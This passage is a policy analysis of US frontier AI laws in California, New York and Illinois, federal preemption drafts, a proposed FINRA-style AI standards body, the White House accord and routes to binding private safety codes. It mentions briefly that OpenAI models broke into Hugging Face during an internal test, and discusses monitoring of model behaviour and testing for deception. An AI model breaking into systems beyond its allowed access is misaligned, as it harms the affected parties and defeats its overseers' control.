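The differences between the AI laws are much easier to reconcile than some of those between states' rules for lawyers. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, although it has to send the report to several agencies. It can also commission an audit for Illinois without changing what it does in other states. But a lawyer could not comply with both a state that required them to reveal a client's plan to hurt someone and a state that forbade it.

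### Equivalence clauses, step by step

All three states let developers follow a federal standard in place of some state duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes a procedure that is broadly the same in each:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.
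2. A developer that wants to use it declares this to the agency.
3. For as long as the developer meets the federal standard, the state treats it as complying with the corresponding state duties.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it has violated state law.

Suppose a federal agency published guidance with a 48-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, and New York designated that guidance. If OpenAI declared that it would follow the guidance and then took 60 hours to report an incident, it would have broken New York law, even though New York's own deadline is 72 hours. New York's attorney general could seek a penalty even if the guidance were not binding under federal law. This is a form of incorporation by reference, except that each developer decides whether the outside text applies to it.

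In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reporting. New York also requires a developer using a federal standard to send the state copies of the reports it files with federal authorities. The Illinois clause lets a developer use a designated federal standard to comply with the whole act, but the standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal rule that covers only incident reports could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

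Under the clauses in all three states, only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents qualify. A private code written by developers or independent experts, however strict, would qualify only if a federal agency first issued it as guidance. The EU Code of Practice does not qualify either.

### The bill that would have accepted the EU code

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have given the EU code legal effect. It would have shielded a developer from liability if its model caused or materially enabled a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it and publish a report on the model. The protection would not have applied if the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

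A developer with a broadly similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, or by signing an agreement letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had proposed these two options to Newsom in August 2025. A separate clause accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework.

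OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, because reckless developers would still have been liable. But the bill would have protected negligent developers, and people who sue after an accident often allege negligence.

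SB 3444 had the same flaw as Lehane's letter: it rewarded developers for promising to follow the EU code, whether or not they kept the promise. The stakes were also higher, because the Illinois bill would have excused signatories from paying the victims of a disaster, whereas Lehane had asked California to excuse them from its transparency rules.

Legislators could have cited an outside code without granting the immunity. One line citing Article 56 brought in a long and detailed European text, and a line citing a private code would be no harder to draft. A state could also treat a breach of the outside code as a breach of its own law, as the clauses on federal standards do.

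### Matching laws or stricter ones

OpenAI and Anthropic both eventually supported SB 315, but they have different hopes for the states. OpenAI calls its strategy reverse federalism. Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a national framework would be best, but that without one, states can pass laws that "mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard. Lehane says states should share three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warns of "policy creep" beyond these elements and of a patchwork that would take developers' resources away from safety, and argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems.

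Anthropic has backed increasingly strict laws. According to Terms.Law (2026), it was the only major developer to endorse SB 53 in 2025, and it then supported bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. The theory is that each state can go further than the last and raise standards across the industry. Anthropic prefers federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but when it endorsed SB 53 it argued that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement.

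The two strategies have been more similar in practice than they sound. In July 2026, when only Illinois required audits, Lehane listed them among the core elements that states should share. OpenAI had praised SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. If other states match Illinois, they will raise the standard that California set, which is what Anthropic wants. Reverse federalism can therefore limit stricter laws only if someone has the authority to decide when the common text is finished, and no company or state does.

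New York is an awkward case for Anthropic's strategy because its legislature passed a much stricter bill than California's SB 53, and the governor then had it rewritten to match California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the heaviest approaches have failed while moderate ones have become law. Illinois has since gone further than California, but only by adding one duty to the law that California and New York already had.

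Critics of state AI regulation object to both strategies. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups.

The complaint about start-ups is weak when applied to these three laws, because their main duties fall on large frontier developers and they apply to a smaller company only if it trains a frontier model. The complaint may be fairer when applied to other state AI laws on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination, where states have not settled on a common text.

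The charge of regulatory capture has some basis, since SB 53 mostly required what the leading developers were already doing. It fits the audit clause less well, because that clause gives outsiders access to documents that companies would rather keep private. The NYU Stern Center reports that Illinois faced fierce lobbying from technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two may have accepted a real burden, or they may have expected to bear it more easily than their rivals.

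According to Akerman, Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, acknowledged that federal action would be better. The bill's backers were open about wanting to influence national policy.

### Other states

According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced transparency bills that overlapped with SB 53 by February 2026. Neither state had enacted one by July, when Illinois became the third state with such a law. Utah's regular session ends in early March, so its bill had almost certainly failed. Michigan's bill had more time because the legislature meets throughout the year and its two-year session runs through December 2026.

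A proposal in Massachusetts takes a different approach. It had not become law when Terms.Law described it in July, and it would put frontier AI rules into a bond bill, which authorises the state to borrow money. Leading AI companies would have to hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk, and the attorney general would enforce the duty. This could go further than Illinois's law, which has an auditor check whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework. An evaluator of catastrophic risk would presumably have to judge whether the model itself is dangerous.

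### How fast the text has spread

New Jersey adopted the Model Rules eleven months after the ABA approved them, and Arizona followed two months later. New York enacted its final text just under six months after Newsom signed California's bill on September 29, 2025, and Illinois did so a little over nine months after the signing.

The AI text spread faster at first, partly because legislatures can move quickly. The Illinois House voted on SB 315 sixteen days after Edly-Allen filed the first amendment.

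Three states are too few to establish a trend. Alabama's ethics code also spread quickly to two states, but no others adopted it for almost a decade. A national code came about twenty years after 1889, although an observer that year could easily have predicted one within a few years.

New York is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its legislators had already decided to regulate frontier AI and passed a bill. They turned to SB 53 because they needed a compromise with the governor and it happened to be available. Illinois is the better example of a state deciding to adopt California's text, because it started from that text.

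All three states are large and have Democratic governors, so we can infer little about smaller or Republican-led ones. Illinois is somewhat encouraging, since the Republican leaders of both chambers sponsored SB 315 and nobody in the House voted against it.

The number of adoptions is also a weaker measure of success for AI than it was for lawyers. When Arkansas adopted the Model Rules, it bound only lawyers in Arkansas. Illinois requires a large developer that does business there to publish a framework and undergo an audit, even if its headquarters are elsewhere, and people in every other state can read the results. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a national compliance standard in practice. If that is right, the remaining states have less reason to pass their own laws, and slow adoption from now on would not show that the text had failed.

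Keeping the three texts consistent will be harder. The ABA has committees that watch for problems in the Model Rules and propose amendments to every state at once. Nobody does this for SB 53. If California extends the law to cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, as OpenAI has asked it to, New York and Illinois will still have the old definition of a critical safety incident. New York's new office might be able to require extra reports by regulation, but Illinois would probably need another bill.

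## 2025 to 2026: federal proposals that could displace state adoption

Congress could stop the spread of California's text by passing a law that overrides it. In May 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The White House and members of both parties have since tried other ways to limit or replace state AI regulation.

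### Two executive orders

On December 11, 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them. The Commerce Department was to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had passed them. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but spare those on child safety and on governments' own use of AI.

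An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption requires an Act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI that SB 53 could conflict with. The task force would therefore have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments. One is that such a state law regulates business in other states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. Another is that forcing a company to disclose information can violate its freedom of speech. That argument is a greater threat to SB 53, because most of the law's duties require companies to publish or report something.

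The order itself removed no state duties and did not stop legislators in New York or Illinois. All three frontier laws were still in place a year later.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed a second order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. It again left state duties unaffected, since a developer could take part in a federal review and still file its reports in California.

The administration soon went further than voluntary reviews, freezing Anthropic's most powerful models overnight that month with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then released it publicly in July after testing with the Commerce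 Department. No state law gives officials comparable power to hold back a model.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane had argued that states should leave technical testing to federal experts, but CAISI, the federal testing centre, was in some disorder. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic.

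### The House draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. The draft would preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

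Much of the draft resembles SB 53. It uses California's revenue threshold and the same figures for casualties and damage in its definition of catastrophic risk, and it would require large developers to publish similar safety frameworks. Its penalties are heavier, at up to $1 million per day. Congress would in effect be the fourth legislature to adopt a version of California's text, and no other legislature could adopt one for three years.

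Trahan's office explained in a document released with the draft that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Federal law would take over their standards on transparency, audits and whistleblowers, and state attorneys general could enforce them. Roll Call points out that the draft itself does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. So the main duties in the state laws would mostly survive in substance, but the states could no longer change them. California would also lose a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. State rules for chatbots or hiring tools would probably survive, since they concern how people use a model. New York's filing requirement is harder to classify because it covers developing, deploying and operating a frontier model.

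AI safety groups criticized the preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a "federal ceiling". His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the proposal's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but did not think it justified preemption.

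Carson's objection is strong. The Illinois House had voted for yearly audits eight days before the draft appeared, and the draft would have stopped states from making that kind of improvement. Three years is also a long time in a field where three states passed laws within about nine months. But the draft would have extended most of the same protections to the whole country at once, while the Model Rules took 25 years to approach nationwide adoption.

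### The Senate draft

By September, Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how far this power should go and who should run the safety tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these details from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and one other person close to the talks.

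The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear which state duties would survive, or whether an exception like the House draft's would protect laws on the use of AI.

In other respects this would be tougher than anything the states have enacted. New York's legislators gave up a ban on unreasonably risky releases to get their bill signed, and Newsom vetoed a California bill with a similar ban. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk might reasonably give up the three state disclosure laws for a working power to stop a release, but it would be a bad trade if negotiators kept the preemption and weakened that power.

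The talks did not produce a law. Cruz cancelled a committee session on the subject before the August recess, and at the end of September the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, called consensus "elusive", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they would probably hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, could veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On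 Hashim's figures, Democrats would be eleven senators and at least 29 representatives short.

Democrats plan to pursue AI legislation despite the president's opposition. According to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Trahan intends to propose that independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards, and to introduce a bill on when companies are liable for what their systems do. Democrats could also attach AI rules to routine bills that Congress must pass each year. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a law is more likely than people expect, partly because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. In the December essay *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that the party cannot wait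 until 2028.

The effect on the states depends largely on whether the new House writes a minimum standard or a maximum one. Under a minimum standard, every existing state duty would survive and states could add to them, as Illinois did with audits. Under a maximum, stricter state laws would lapse. None of the plans Reuters described settles this. Democrats have good reason to protect stricter state laws, since Democratic governors signed all three, and Trahan has seen how her party's allies react to preemption. But Trahan accepted preemption in June to get a bipartisan draft, and Republicans whose votes the party needs may demand it again. The summary of Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, similarly concludes that the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

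### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different federal route on July 14, 2026. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested a national standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body funded by the industry it regulates. It makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

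The leading AI companies would fund the new body. Independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, would hold a majority on its board, and industry, government and the open-source community would also have seats. The staff would develop benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier", update them as the technology advanced, and test those models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Government agencies and laboratories would help with tests involving national security. The body would also encourage companies to publish documentation for their models, protect the models from theft and pay for safety research. If the dangers grew, it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

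At first, companies would submit their models voluntarily. Axios gives the review period as up to 30 days before release, whereas Kahn gives it as at least 30. The difference matters commercially because only Axios's version limits the delay. Hassabis wrote that making the tests formal "could quickly follow" once they had proved "effective and robust". Every frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would then have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

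Hassabis hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, by then a former White House AI czar, preferred it to direct government regulation. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and that would put the body under the SEC. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had instead proposed a government agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

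### How FINRA differs from the ABA

The ABA and FINRA are both private bodies that write rules for a profession or industry, but FINRA can punish people who break them.

| | ABA | FINRA | Hassabis's body at first | Hassabis's body once mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Lawyers who choose to join | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public, by law | Developers that choose to submit models | Every developer that wants to deploy a frontier model in the US |
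| Who makes its rules binding | State courts, one at a time | The SEC, for the whole country | Nobody | Presumably Congress |
| What happens to violators | Nothing, unless a state acts | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Bad publicity | No access to the US market |

FINRA's rules are effective because membership is compulsory. A lawyer who resigns from the ABA can keep practising, but a brokerage that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. Federal supervision makes that power acceptable. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and firms can appeal their penalties to the SEC. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body probably cannot hold such power on its own.

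Federal supervision also protected brokers from the antitrust liability that lawyers faced. Ten days after its *Goldfarb* ruling against lawyers' minimum fees, the Supreme Court held in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) that stockbrokers' fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power to oversee them. An AI standards body under federal supervision might therefore be able to organise a slowdown that would be very risky for companies to agree on among themselves. The body would lack that protection during its voluntary phase, when companies would be deciding whether to trust it.

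Moving to mandatory testing would almost certainly need a new statute. Kahn overstates in calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them, since federal energy regulators oversee a private body that writes binding rules for the electricity grid. The SEC's authority over stockbrokers does not extend to companies that train AI models, so a compulsory version of Hassabis's plan would have to pass the same Congress that has failed to agree on a bill.

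A voluntary national body would leave every state duty in place. If Congress made the body's tests compulsory, it could either preempt state laws or preserve them. Preserving them is workable in finance, where state regulators still license brokers and prosecute fraud alongside FINRA. A combined system might leave model testing to the national body while states kept their rules on whistleblowers and published safety frameworks.

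### Objections to the FINRA model

Critics of Hassabis's plan mostly think that a body paid by the AI companies would be too lenient with them. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable". FINRA's record gives this view some support. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors, and Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than pay for compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but used it on none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Its clients may benefit from that conclusion, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA restricted no firms at all.

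Hassabis's main answer is the independent majority on the board, but that may not be enough, because FINRA has one too. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire interests of their own. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose separating the work so that money from outside the industry funds the definition of "safe", companies fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions run the tests.

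FINRA can count on its members' fees because they cannot leave, but in the voluntary phase an AI developer could stop paying, or stop sharing its models, as soon as it disliked a result. Nguyen and her colleagues would put funding and access in the same multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They would also include models that companies use internally but have not released. That seems sensible, and it would cover cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before any release.

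Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety non-profit, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise roadmap to mandatory rules. Without a date or a test for when the body is "effective and robust", companies could stay in the voluntary phase indefinitely. Bengio also asked for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

Even an honest, well-funded body would face other difficulties. Its findings could help someone build a weapon, and its access to every company's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. Tests of AI models are also much less settled than inspections of a brokerage's accounts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, since a passing score may mean little after the model changes. They still think such a body could be reasonable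 if its designers get these choices right. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but suspects it may be the closest thing available under the current administration, which does not want a licensing system.

### The White House accord

The administration first tried a looser approach. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

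The accord is one page long, plus a page for signatures. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised four layers of control. The first is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses them, and a committee of independent board members oversees everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

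Trump compared the document to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a federal task force that follows up on the accord. One of its vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who had been very suspicious of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If the period runs from that date, it ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report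 from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models.

The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and will aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

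The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, does not name anyone to write the minimum standards. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own, as developers already do with their safety frameworks. But the companies have also promised to develop standards together, so they could agree on a shared text. That text would be the closest thing yet to a private model code for frontier AI, and the six companies that wrote it would all have to follow it.

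Joint drafting would carry antitrust risk if the text restricted output or releases, even if the president approved the text. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because only Congress could have exempted them.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Trump described it as "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball. The audit promise is also much less specific than Illinois's audit clause, and it lets companies decide details such as how often to hold an audit and what to publish.

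Existing law might still punish some broken promises. The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers, which could include falsely claiming to have hired an independent auditor. If a large developer wrote its accord promises into its SB 53 framework, California's attorney general could enforce them. The accord does not displace any state duties, and for now a state law is the clearest way to make its promises enforceable.

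## From 2027: how a private AI safety code could become binding

### Lawyers and AI developers

The Model Rules govern about 1.3 million people, each of whom needs a licence that a state court can take away. A safety code for frontier AI would govern a few companies, mostly based in California, that don't need a licence. New York's filing requirement is the closest equivalent to a licence, and Illinois's SB 315 includes a similar requirement. Illinois will publish a list of companies that have filed, but it has no power to remove a company from the list for unsafe work.

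The comparison is weakest on enforcement. When the Arkansas Supreme Court adopted the Model Rules, it already had a disciplinary committee and the power to disbar lawyers, so the ABA could write a one-sentence rule on diligence and leave enforcement to the state. Anyone who drafts an AI code has to propose the enforcement too, and then persuade a legislature to create it. That is harder than persuading a court, which can adopt rules by order after inviting comments. California's governor has already vetoed one frontier AI bill, and New York's insisted on weakening another.

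Lawyers' discipline also depends on complaints, often from clients who know that their lawyer missed a deadline. People exposed to an AI catastrophe would usually not know about the danger until the harm occurred, so an AI code needs somebody to inspect the company beforehand. The ABA had decades of court decisions and two earlier codes to work from, whereas AI developers have not settled which test results should stop a release.

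Other differences help a private drafter. Judges are lawyers and could have written ethics rules themselves, but few legislators have trained an AI model, so a good draft would save them much more work than it saved judges. Enforcement could also be simpler, because a state attorney general could read every large developer's safety framework, while Arkansas alone opened hundreds of lawyer disciplinary files in 2025. And a code adopted by two or three large states would protect people in all fifty, whereas the ABA needed every state to adopt its rules.

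States could copy a private AI code about as easily as they copied the Model Rules, but its drafter could not count on an existing system to enforce it.

### Licensing AI engineers

In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes creating such a system by licensing AI engineers. Congress or state legislatures would first have to require a licence to build AI. A licensing board would then set the qualifications, write mandatory technical and ethical standards, and discipline engineers who broke them. The most serious penalty would be the loss of the licence.

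In a longer article on the same idea, Sharma (2025) recommends a single federal board, because AI products cross state lines. Her plan would therefore use licensing, as the legal profession does, but without state-by-state adoption. She also wants one engineer to take responsibility for each finished product. Her example is the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The lead engineer argued that each engineer answered only for their own part. A professional committee disagreed, and held the engineer whose seal approved the final design responsible for all of it. Under Sharma's plan, an AI engineer who approved a product would answer for everything from the training data to the red-teaming.

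The licence would also protect engineers. Today, an engineer ordered to skip a safety check can object or resign. A licensed engineer could reply that skipping it would be malpractice, much as a doctor can refuse to see twice as many patients if care would suffer.

One objection is that companies, not engineers, decide what to build. Sharma answers that executives lack the expertise to know what is feasible or wise, and that hospital boards also have to accept what their doctors tell them about clinical work. That answer is convincing when the dispute is about a skipped test. It is less convincing when the decision is whether to train or release a model, because an executive can make that decision after hearing from the engineers. A company could also look for another licensed engineer who was willing to sign. Lawyers were licensed long before Enron collapsed, yet Congress still thought it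 necessary to order the SEC to write rules for lawyers who found fraud at client companies.

Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care while the field is so young and its members agree on so little. Sharma thinks this is a reason to create a profession, since a licensing board would force engineers to agree on at least a minimum standard. She points to psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing. The manual shows that a profession can write detailed standards on an uncertain subject, but six years is longer than AI safety frameworks have existed.

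Economists and others have long complained that licensed professions use their boards to keep out competitors. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma acknowledges this danger. She would put more members of the public on the board and let a separate agency, such as the FTC, enforce the standards. She would also fund the board properly, because state medical boards have too few staff to monitor doctors well.

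Some critics would avoid licences altogether. Dean Ball, who is a policy analyst and not a legislator, drafted a federal bill on frontier AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). In its opening findings, he calls tort law, under which people sue for harm, "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a technology that changes quickly.

The scope of the licence may be the most serious problem for frontier AI. Sharma would exempt research, arguing that engineers in research labs are not building systems for the public. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and under this exemption the engineers who ran that test might not have needed a licence.

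According to Fordham University's *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic oath for AI*, a witness mentioned the proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. Sharma concedes that creating the profession would take years. A code addressed to companies could take effect sooner.

### Copying a clause into statute

Suppose a private body published a safety code with this clause: "An outside auditor checks each year that the developer followed its safety framework." Nobody would have to obey it, but a legislature could make it law by copying the sentence into a bill and passing it.

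Insurance regulators have had some success with this method. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, approved a model law on data security in 2017. It requires insurers to run a security programme and certify to the state each year that they comply. South Carolina enacted the law first, in 2018, and more than twenty states have followed. The association borrowed much of the text from a regulation New York had issued earlier in 2017, much as the ABA had borrowed from Alabama.

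The association had advantages that a private AI drafter would lack. Its members were public officials who could recommend the text to their own legislatures and would enforce it once enacted. The Treasury Department also pressured the states by recommending that Congress step in if they had not adopted uniform rules within five years.

Copying the audit clause into a statute gives it a secure legal basis, because elected legislators have approved every word. But a statute needs more than a one-sentence clause. The Illinois audit provision runs to several hundred words because legislators also had to settle matters such as conflicts of interest and access to documents. A private drafter could write these details once and offer the text to every state.

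The private body that drafted the code would then lose control of the text that states had enacted. If auditors found a loophole, the body could amend its own code within weeks, but each state that had copied the old clause would have to pass a new bill.

### Incorporation by reference

A legislature could cite the private code instead of copying its text, by requiring developers to comply with "the audit clause of the 2027 edition". American building law works largely this way. The International Code Council, a private non-profit, publishes a model building code and revises it every three years. States and cities adopt a particular edition by citing it, usually with local changes.

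Citing an existing edition is generally safe, because legislators can read it before they vote. Problems arise when the private body changes the text. Suppose the 2027 edition of the AI code required a yearly audit, and the 2029 edition required one only every third year. If the statute cited the 2027 edition, developers would still need a yearly audit. If it cited the code "as amended", the private body could weaken state law without a legislative vote, or add duties that no legislator had approved.

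Courts in some states hold that a law adopting future editions of a private code hands legislative power to people whom voters did not elect. Pennsylvania, for example, used to require doctors to measure injured workers' disabilities under "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. The association published new editions after the law passed, and workers could lose benefits as a result. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's supreme court struck the provision down. The next year, legislators passed a new law that named a specific edition. New Mexico's supreme court, however, had upheld a similar reference to the same guide in 1996.

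The objection would be stronger if AI developers wrote the code themselves. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law under which the largest coal producers and a majority of miners could set working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the private parties' interests could conflict with those of the competitors they regulated.

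A state agency can reduce the problem by reviewing each new edition and adopting it by regulation after public comment. New York's new AI office can make rules, so it is the obvious candidate. But legislators gave it that power mainly for reporting and transparency, and they had earlier dropped an audit requirement from the bill. A developer could argue that the office had no authority to restore that requirement. Clearer wording in the statute would prevent that dispute.

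Secrecy is another difficulty, because people must be able to read the law they have to obey. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that a man could post two Texas towns' building codes online, even though a private body owned the copyright in the model text. Unlike an audit clause, a clause describing how to test whether an AI model can help build a biological weapon might contain sensitive details. Its drafters would then have to put those details in a confidential annex, which a legislature could not easily make binding.

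### Recognition as equivalent

Hospital accreditation is the best-known example of compliance with a private code counting as compliance with a public one. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it treated hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, a private body, as meeting most of the programme's safety conditions. Accreditation was voluntary, but accredited hospitals could usually avoid a separate government inspection.

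The arrangement spared the government much inspection work, but the Joint Commission missed many problems. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that the Joint Commission had failed to identify most of the hospitals in which state inspectors found serious deficiencies. Congress ended the Joint Commission's special status in 2008, and it now has to apply to the Medicare agency for approval, as its competitors do.

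State AI laws would need an amendment to do something similar, because their equivalence clauses accept only federal texts. Suppose the Illinois legislature let its emergency management agency designate private codes as well. The agency would find the sample clause too weak to match the state's audit provision, because the clause does not bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or require anyone to publish the results. The private body would have to add those rules. A developer could then follow the code, and missing an audit would violate Illinois law.

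The European Commission has made a looser promise of "increased trust" to companies that sign its Code of Practice, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. An American agency could informally do the same, but a developer relying on that promise would have little protection if a new attorney general disagreed.

An agency also needs a published text to compare with its own law. The federal government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models was still secret on September 9, 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to release it. A state could more easily assess a published private code.

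### Criteria for auditors in Illinois

Illinois already requires the yearly audit, so a private code there would mainly have to explain how to do one. Auditors need auditing standards for gathering and weighing evidence, and criteria to measure the company against. Illinois legislators left the auditing standards to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The criteria are the duties in the law's main section, which include following the company's own safety framework.

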